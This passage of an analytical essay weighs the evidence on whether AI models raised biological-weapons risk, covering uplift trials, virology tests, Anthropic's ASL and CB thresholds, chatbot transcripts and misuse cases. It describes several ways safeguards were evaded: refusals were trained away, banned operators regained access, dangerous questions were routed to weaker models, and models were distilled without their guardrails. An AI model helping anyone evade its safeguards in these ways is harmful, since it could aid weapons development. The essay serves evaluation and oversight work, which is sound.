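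OpenAI discloses in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. Walsh reports that this drew public criticism. OpenAI had reason to apply the correction, because a researcher who measures many things and reports only the best result will often report a fluke. But the critics also have a point, because accuracy was the most natural measure of danger in this trial and a threshold this strict will miss many real effects. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming a single main measure before it saw the data, but it does not mention doing so in its report.

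OpenAI wrote that the usual methods are poorly suited to this kind of work because they protect against false alarms, when a developer may do far more harm by overlooking a real danger than by worrying unnecessarily. Oddly, OpenAI used one of the strictest protections against false alarms in the same report.

The trial can't show whether a model helps trained people more than beginners. The biologists gained more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. The students also had a median age of 25 and more education than OpenAI had intended, so they were not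 typical beginners.

The scoring could also hide progress. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same category. OpenAI reasoned that the early mistake would have ruined the later steps anyway. This is realistic for someone who makes a single attempt, but Walsh points out that it treats a person who made one early mistake much like someone who found nothing useful. The gains in completeness may also be inflated, because language models write long answers, while people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find.

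OpenAI learned from the internet-only participants that dangerous information, including advice on solving laboratory problems, was easier to find online than it had thought. Since biological terrorism is still rare, OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back. This is close to 1a3orn's objection that a lack of information might not be what stops them.

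### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic's trials used a similar design with fewer people and newer models. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports small controlled studies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which participants answered written questions about acquiring a biological weapon and planning its use. The participants were Anthropic employees and people recruited through Sepal AI, a company. Some of the recruits used a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to be less likely to refuse.

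People with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some experts who questioned the model directly saw improvements in its knowledge, while others thought it made too many critical errors to guide anyone through a whole attack. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

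Anthropic had set a threshold in advance for one of these trials. An average score of 80% among people with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, according to the model's system card as quoted in a comment on the LessWrong discussion page *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The threshold addresses a question OpenAI had left open, how much uplift should cause concern. But it applies to the assisted group's score, not to the difference between the groups. If the internet-only group scored 75% and the group with Claude scored 80%, the trial would meet the threshold with little uplift. If the scores were 20% and 70%, it would not meet the threshold, even though the model would have raised the average score by 50 percentage points.

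A trial of Claude Opus 4 gave a clearer result two months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes groups of eight to ten people recruited through Sepal AI and a similar firm, Mercor. They had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, which Gryphon's team had joined by then, graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at the other six developers, evidently not counting OpenAI's 2024 trial.

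Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Critical errors are the more useful measure because a plan can score well on most points and still fail from one mistake. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.

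Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's study, because the two had similar designs and models had become much better in between. But the trials also differed in ways that would have increased the uplift Anthropic measured. RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, and Anthropic's participants did not. RAND's teams also had seven weeks, enough for a patient team to find most of what it needed in the scientific literature. In two days, someone without a model may run out of time, so someone with a model that only saves time will produce a much better plan. Both deadlines are valid, but the shorter one measures how much a model helps someone who would soon give up, rather than someone persistent.

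The groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could noticeably change a group's average. A small trial can detect a large effect, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic system card, the company was still running trials like this in 2026. In one on virology, people without a model got an average of 27% of the available marks, and people with a version of Claude Mythos Preview that could carry out tasks by itself got 68%. People who used Mythos Preview also made fewer critical errors than people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 (an average of 4.3 compared with 6.6), although a plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

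### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these trials tested what people could write. In 2024, Anthropic also ran a small pilot in a real laboratory, where eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, because nearly everyone did well even without Claude, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believed, though tacit knowledge should matter least in basic procedures.

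A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, paid for the trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

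The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without classifier filters. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

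The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus, and measure genetic material. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need.

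The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76, so the trial gave no evidence that models helped people complete all three tasks.

The other results were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

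Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that a person with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 out of 100 people would succeed with the internet alone, about 43 would succeed with a model, though the true number could plausibly be from 22 to 79. The researchers estimated a chance of about 86% that models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

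Far fewer people completed the central tasks than either the researchers or outside forecasters had expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with a model would complete them. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and people with good forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the forecasters expected the models to at least double people's chances. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 forecasts too, because Anthropic and Gryphon also had to rely on experts' judgement of how much good answers would help someone.

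The trial left out some problems a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Participants worked on the steps separately and didn't have to combine them into one project. Success would therefore not have shown that someone could do the whole job alone. But participants had only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, and the researchers warned against treating the result as a worst case.

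### Why paper and laboratory give different answers

Another trial from February 2026 makes the contrast clearer because it used some of the same models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came from SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and two universities. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the tests, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

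In that trial, ten people did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. A few participants found some of the questions online, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. These weaknesses seem too small to explain the whole gap between a fourfold gain at the computer and, at most, a modest one in the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that plans and exam answers are text, which language models can produce. A novice can get full marks by copying a correct paragraph without understanding it, but in the laboratory they have to understand it well enough to act on it.

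A wrong ingredient can also stop an experiment, whereas in a written plan it may lose only a few marks. In Hong's trial, the models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some novices must have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph to one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

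Tacit knowledge probably also explains some of the gap. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense, since someone learning to handle cells would rather watch a person do it. This fits Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written answers leave out much of what matters. But growing cells was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. It was also the task where models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder, and the models' written advice on assembling DNA was often wrong. A better model could correct that advice without anyone having to put tacit knowledge into words.

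In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published a year after its own trial, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' answers to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. After the laboratory trial, that inference looks less reliable for novices, but it could still be right for people with more training, whom the trial excluded.

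### What a small trial can rule out

The success rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% with only the internet. There were only nine successes in total, so a few lucky or unlucky people could have changed the result, and the difference doesn't prove that models don't help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate really is 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%.

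Hong and colleagues also calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

Even a twofold uplift could matter greatly for a weapon that might kill many people, so a developer should ask how large an effect a trial can rule out. OpenAI's trial could detect only very large effects, while RAND's could detect a difference of about one point out of nine. The combined analysis of the laboratory trial found that an uplift of more than about 2.6 times was unlikely for novices doing a typical task with mid-2025 models.

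The same uncertainty applies to claims of danger. A trial too small to detect an effect gives no reason to believe one exists, and the interval from the laboratory trial includes the possibility that models made people slightly worse at the tasks.

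## Whether the two-to-three-year warning came true

Amodei's forecast was about the AI systems of July 2025 to July 2026. By the end of that period, models were much better at difficult biology questions, and Anthropic was treating its best ones as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. But nobody has shown publicly that a model can supply everything an attacker lacks, and there is no known mass attack that a model made possible.

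The warning combined three claims: that models would contain more knowledge, that people would be able to do more with them, and that attacks would become more likely. More knowledge in the models doesn't necessarily let people do more. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, novices could consult knowledgeable models but still rarely finished the work. Greater ability also wouldn't make attacks more likely if nobody who gained it wanted to use it.

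### Why the forecast is hard to score

In his written testimony, Amodei warned of "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI systems would supply "all the missing pieces" unless developers had suitable safeguards in place. All three parts of that warning make it hard to check.

A forecaster can be right that a risk is substantial even if the event never happens. Amodei had suggested odds of 50-50, and a single outcome can barely count against a 50% forecast. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A sceptic who had said 10% would score 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't, so the outcome is a much harder test of the sceptic's forecast than of Amodei's.

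Anthropic also never published a list of the missing pieces. Gryphon's rubric was close to one, and the most direct test would be to put the rubric's questions to a 2026 model and publish the score next to the one from 2023. Anthropic has published neither score, so readers have to rely on other people's tests and on thresholds that Anthropic wrote later for slightly different purposes.

The condition about guardrails is the biggest difficulty in judging the forecast. The leading companies sell their models with safeguards, so most people never see the situation Amodei described. When a public chatbot refuses to help, users can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model had little to offer anyway. Developers can tell because they keep versions without safeguards for testing. Their reports on those versions are the best evidence on the written forecast, though outsiders can't check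 them.

The spoken version, which Fox News quoted, has no such condition and adds that AI would enable "many more actors" to carry out large attacks. It is easier to check, and nothing on the public record suggests that AI had done this by July 2026.

### How much more the models know

The best evidence of what models know is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The questions often include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge that can be put into words. SecureBio tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. According to Epoch AI, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that within a year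 Claude had gone from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them.

This partly answers a question the blogger 1a3orn had asked about the 2023 project, which was whether anyone had looked for the same knowledge online. The virologists could search online, and they still got nearly four in five questions wrong. A model that does better than they did probably offers help that a search engine doesn't, at least to a person with limited time.

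But because the experts scored so low, a model can beat almost all of them and still be wrong more often than right. A model that scored 40%, for example, would far outscore the average virologist but still give bad advice on 60% of problems.

In December 2025, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told a House subcommittee about a test that was closer to laboratory work. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025) reports that the best models had outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, and that the code they wrote had run in a real laboratory. A robot could supply some of the manual skill that a novice lacks. Models still did worse than experts on a very hard academic test of multi-step reasoning, and they were far from able to work as independent computational biologists. Five months into Amodei's forecast period, Pannu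 still expected AI to play an increasing part in serious biological risks "in the coming years".

Epoch AI points out that high scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A model that does badly on a biology test probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not be useful to an attacker, because real projects contain problems the test doesn't cover. Models now score nearly perfectly on most older public tests, so those tests can no longer show whether one new model is more dangerous than another.

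Still, models almost certainly know much more biology than they did in 2023, and neither side's argument depends on denying it.

### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after the Senate hearing, and applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Anthropic had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main new protection was a set of classifier filters aimed at a narrow class of harmful information.

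Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was that dangerous. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, the month the forecast period began. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology under its own safety policy.

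Two of the leading developers had therefore stopped giving assurances at almost exactly the time Amodei had predicted. This supports his prediction, but being unable to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one. A company that wants to be 95% sure a model is harmless will apply the safeguards to a model it thinks has a 6% chance of being dangerous. Neither company published its estimate of the probability that its model was dangerous.

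Anthropic's own test for Opus 4 was also difficult to interpret. Epoch AI noticed that in the attack-planning trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score. A threshold of 125% makes sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range of the scale, though it is hard to see how that information could help an attacker.

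Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying the safeguards. These judgements are compatible because a precaution can be reasonable without evidence that harm is imminent. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the subject was "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and that people within the company disagreed about the size of the risk.

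### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2026 Anthropic was judging its models against two thresholds, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

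Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms. Fable models are for general use and have stricter safeguards, while Mythos models are for vetted customers. The table shows the judgements Anthropic published around the end of the forecast period.

| Model | Date of judgement | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "much less clear" than for earlier models |
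| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Judged to be reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

Anthropic published the judgement on Opus 5 one day before the third anniversary of Amodei's testimony. The verb changes in the table because Anthropic's own wording changed. In June and July it wrote that it would "treat" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, which could still be a precaution. In September it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The difference may only be a matter of drafting, but taken literally, it means that in 16 months Anthropic went from being unable to rule out this kind of help to believing that a model could give it.

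Amodei warned that more people would become able to take the difficult steps in making a weapon. His forecast did not depend on novel weapons, so CB-1 is a closer match for it than CB-2. The fact that no model has reached CB-2 is therefore weaker evidence that he exaggerated than it seems.

But CB-1 is also a lower bar than Amodei's prediction. A model can help someone meaningfully without filling in all the missing pieces, and that person may still be unable to succeed.

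Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 comes closest to the wording of the forecast. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it thought the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This meets the forecast's condition about guardrails and falls within the three years. But Amodei had warned mainly that more people could become able to carry out an attack, and a well-resourced group already has money, laboratories and probably trained staff.

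The ability also varied among Anthropic's models. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same month, gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

All of these judgements come from Anthropic, which made the forecast, wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results. Epoch AI thinks AI companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. Anthropic may also like to see its early warnings confirmed, which would push it towards finding danger. Readers can't tell which influence is stronger, and Anthropic's word is the main evidence until outside testers publish their own results on the unprotected models.

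### What the tests leave out

Epoch AI also objects that answering questions about making something doesn't show that a person can make it. Multiple-choice questions and written plans can't test manual skill, and the companies' tests covered the difficulty of getting equipment at most marginally. Virologists describe the laboratories needed to make synthetic viruses as expensive and hard to acquire without someone noticing.

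Epoch AI considered neither objection conclusive. Virologists discussing the dangers of synthetic viruses don't treat manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory through their work, so an attacker might not have to build one.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg wrote that analysis for Epoch AI in June 2025, before the results of the large laboratory trial. The trial tested their doubts in practice and found no evidence that models helped novices complete the main set of tasks. It is the best available evidence against the idea that "many more actors" had become capable by the start of the forecast period. But its participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's stronger statements are about models from a year later. For those later models, the published evidence of uplift comes from tests of written work, such as the virology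 trial with Claude Mythos Preview.

The claim that people can do more with AI is well supported for planning and writing, but much less so for laboratory work. Ho and Berg warned that even laboratory trials might not settle the question, because a trial's design can cause it to overestimate or underestimate uplift.

### The transcripts of April 2026

In April 2026, scientists who had tested chatbots for biological dangers shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times. In them, models, including some on sale to the public, explained how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in a public place. A few also suggested ways to avoid detection.

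David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said a company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. In his account, the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then laid out a plan for an attack. He said it was answering questions that he "hadn't thought to ask". Relman did not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were inadequate.

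The experts in the 2023 red teaming knew what to ask, but novices often don't. Not knowing what to ask is less of a barrier to causing harm if a model offers the next step unprompted.

Kevin Esvelt provided conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found only public and harmless information in Esvelt's chats with an older version of Gemini, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests in the collection. OpenAI said the ChatGPT example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

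The disagreement was sharpest over a recipe for a new toxin that Claude had given Esvelt. The toxin was meant for animals, but he thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, who leads safety work at Anthropic, disagreed, saying that "plausible-sounding text" was different from "what they'd need to act". She also said Anthropic had set its models to refuse biological questions aggressively, even though this meant refusing some harmless ones.

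The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists improve a plan, since experienced people often find it harder to weaponize a virus than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus at all and compared the task to rebuilding a Swiss watch, but he too was worried about experienced people.

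Readers can't decide who is right, because the newspaper withheld the dangerous details. Each side also had a stake in the dispute, since the companies were defending their products and The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright. Nobody reported comparing the answers with what someone could have found by searching, or having a less expert person try to use them. The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards were letting some alarming material through in 2026, but they provide little evidence of how much that material would have helped anyone. The specialists who took them most seriously were thinking of users who already had training.

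### The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed

Five months later, Anthropic published five cases of real users in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each of the biological cases, researchers had used Claude, or tried to, for work that could contribute to medicine or to a weapon. They came from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and had hidden their location or identity.

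Claude's contribution varied a great deal:

- In the first case, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful, and a military institute was going to carry it out.
- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models kept the work on Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company thought most of the help was clerical.
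- A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
- The last two cases involved the computer design of toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

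Some press coverage made the first case sound more successful than it was. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reported that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts. Anthropic did block the original requests and close the accounts, but the operator of the service the researchers were using regained access within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results.

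Anthropic does not know what the researchers were trying to achieve. It wrote that they were working scientists and that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It added that scientists in such programmes may not know the purpose of their work, as was true of many in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in an interview for *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company didn't know "if the research was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

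Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had reviewed the findings before publication, was less cautious, telling Volz they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic's published account doesn't establish that any of the five researchers was developing a weapon. In 2023, too, others had described Anthropic's findings in stronger terms than the company had.

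The cases were also unusual because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic wrote that it took the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern want American models badly enough to get around its controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". These scientists already had training and institutions behind them, so Claude may have saved them time without adding to the number of people who could make a weapon. This differs from the danger Amodei described in 2023, and may be more serious if models keep improving. Anthropic said its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it could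 no longer give this assurance about its current models.

### Whether the guardrails were in place

Amodei had warned in his written testimony that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model or adapt an open one. The condition in his forecast could therefore be met somewhere even if Claude's safeguards worked perfectly.

By 2026 there were signs of this. The operator in Anthropic's first case began sending biology questions to other companies' models, which were more willing to answer. The New York Times cited a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing dangerous biological requests.

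Anthropic also accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when few of the copied answers are about biology. The copy doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

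None of this shows that an unprotected model as capable as Mythos 5 was available by July 2026. The strongest models had guardrails, though with gaps, and other models had weaker ones. The guardrails were also largely up to the companies. More than two years after Amodei asked senators to make testing compulsory, Pannu told Congress that US developers could choose whether to report their safety tests to the government.

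### Whether attacks have become likelier

The New York Times reported that there have been a few dozen biological attacks around the world since 1970, all fairly small, and that most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely. Dozens of experts also told its reporters that AI was one of several advances that had meaningfully increased the risk. No one has a count of attacks that could confirm these opinions.

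The closest thing to a real case was an arrest in India, where police accused a doctor of preparing a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information he wanted was already available online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment. If the accusation is true, it shows that people who want to cause harm ask chatbots for help, as they would use a search engine, but not that the answers helped him make the toxin.

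The absence of a mass attack is also weak evidence. Suppose the chance of one was 1% a year before these models existed, and the models tripled it to 3%. The chance of a year without an attack would only fall from 99% to 97%, and the chance of ten such years in a row would still be 74% at the higher rate. The danger can grow a great deal before anyone could detect the change by counting attacks, so the argument has to rely heavily on tests of models and trials with volunteers.

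The evidence of AI misuse is firmer in cybersecurity than in biology. In 2023, Amodei had also named cybersecurity as a field where AI might be misused within two to three years. In September 2026, Anthropic described criminals who had broken into a software company and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, notes that risks are harder to assess in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, Anthropic had found draft grant applications and progress reports written by scientists whose intentions it could not determine.

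## How expert-led testing became routine

By 2026, Anthropic was publishing judgements about biological weapons when it released major new models. In July 2023, it had written that it wanted "a repeatable way" to test for such dangers. Its work with Gryphon was largely the template for its own later testing, and the company's documents show how that happened. The case that the work was also a template for other developers and for governments is weaker, because OpenAI had started similar work earlier and British officials were arranging access to models before Anthropic said anything publicly about the work.

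Later testers could have copied five parts of the 2023 exercise, only some of which were new at the time: using outside specialists, agreeing on threat models before testing, having experts grade responses against a rubric, testing a model with some safeguards removed, and publishing a summary while keeping the detailed results private.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft had already done

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about six months before Gryphon started working with AI developers, and released the model in March 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the 41 experts came mainly from 13 fields, so an even split would have put about three of them on biological risk. They tested GPT-4 in several rounds as OpenAI added safeguards, and OpenAI summarised the results in the system card, the report it published with the model.

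Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and put together a team to test it because it wanted to use the model in its own products. More than 20 employees questioned the model before Microsoft had added any safeguards. The team also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the model, then interviewed them about the risks. Later, more than 50 employees tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds with its safeguards on. Microsoft concluded that it needed both kinds of test to learn what the model could do and what a customer could get from the product.

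Other companies were using outside specialists, giving testers models with fewer safeguards, and publishing summaries before Anthropic published its post. Anthropic didn't invent these practices, but its own crowdworker study had recommended outside specialists in 2022.

Threat models and rubrics are harder to find in the earlier work. OpenAI started testing with a hypothesis about which subjects were riskiest and adjusted it as results came in. This is a sensible way to look for unforeseen problems, but it doesn't establish which steps an attacker has to get through, what he lacks at each one, or how often the model has to be right. OpenAI described the exercise as qualitative, and its case study reports no score that could be compared with the next model's, whereas Anthropic could run Gryphon's rubric again.

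A developer that hires a few virologists today could be following OpenAI's example as much as Anthropic's. Scoring models on a fixed set of expert questions that cover each stage of an attack is closer to what Gryphon did.

### A condition for building larger models

Eight weeks after its post, Anthropic made such testing a requirement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or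 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

Anthropic cited its July post on the red teaming as a basis for classifying Claude 2, and called its planned biology tests "a more systematized version" of that work. It also reused some of the wording. In July, Anthropic was concerned that its models sometimes gave sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed answers. The RSP used the same four qualities, plus frequency, as test criteria. Before Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model, experts would have to try and fail to get information that was good enough on those five measures to significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

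The RSP also helps identify which version of Claude the experts tested in 2023. Anthropic described the model as "similar to Claude 2", which could still mean an early version of Claude 2 or an unreleased related model.

Anthropic added that the tests had shown this model to be "strictly below ASL-3". The tests could not establish that, because Anthropic defined ASL-3 by comparison with search engines and textbooks, and the experts' project had included no such comparison. Anthropic also published the definition after the experts had finished their work, so they probably didn't have it when they were testing. The rating was probably correct, since RAND and OpenAI later found no statistically significant benefit from models of about the same generation, but in September 2023 it rested on expert judgement.

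#### Two tests in place of one

The results of the 2023 exercise mixed up two things, what the model knew and how well its refusals worked. The RSP separated them.

Anthropic would decide whether a model was ASL-3 by looking at its underlying knowledge and ignoring its refusals, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. Experts would then test whether an ASL-3 model was safe to release by attacking the version customers would use, with every safeguard working.

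Anthropic expected the release test to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject, and wanted world-class experts to work alongside people skilled at prompting. It ruled out students and people with only general expertise. Anthropic also wrote that the testing might include controlled comparisons, with participants about as skilled as real attackers.

#### How often to test

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. To get early warning, Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model that had just triggered one would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

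Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the alarm level at 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next one comes at 396 units. That test triggers the alarm while the model is still about a third short of the dangerous level.

The factor of six is the weak point because nobody knew how much extra computing separated a worrying score on a biology test from a dangerous model. Anthropic admitted in the same document that this was unclear. If the true factor were three, the dangerous level would be 300 units, and training could pass it before the next test unless one of the three-monthly tests happened to fall in between.

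Three months is also too short to repeat a six-month project. Anthropic planned to use tests of increasing difficulty. It might start with simple multiple-choice questions and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. Experts would design the tests and return for the difficult cases, but they wouldn't have to question every new model for 150 hours.

#### The promise to pause

From September, if a test gave a bad result and Anthropic did not have the required safeguards ready, the company would stop training until it had investigated the risk. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. Only Anthropic could enforce these rules.

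This idea came from outside the biosecurity project. Anthropic credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, were developing, and also mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Much of the structure came from ARC Evals, as did the tests of whether a model could copy itself, while the biology came from the red teaming.

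Gryphon probably also contributed to the next stage. Anthropic planned to define its biological threat models with the help of world-class experts, through "a written report and series of workshops". These were very likely the workshops on wider misuse of biology that Gryphon held for the company, though the RSP does not name the firm.

Anthropic expected that the ASL-3 requirements would start to matter "in the next year or two". It first applied them to a model 20 months later, in May 2025.

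### How the method reached other companies

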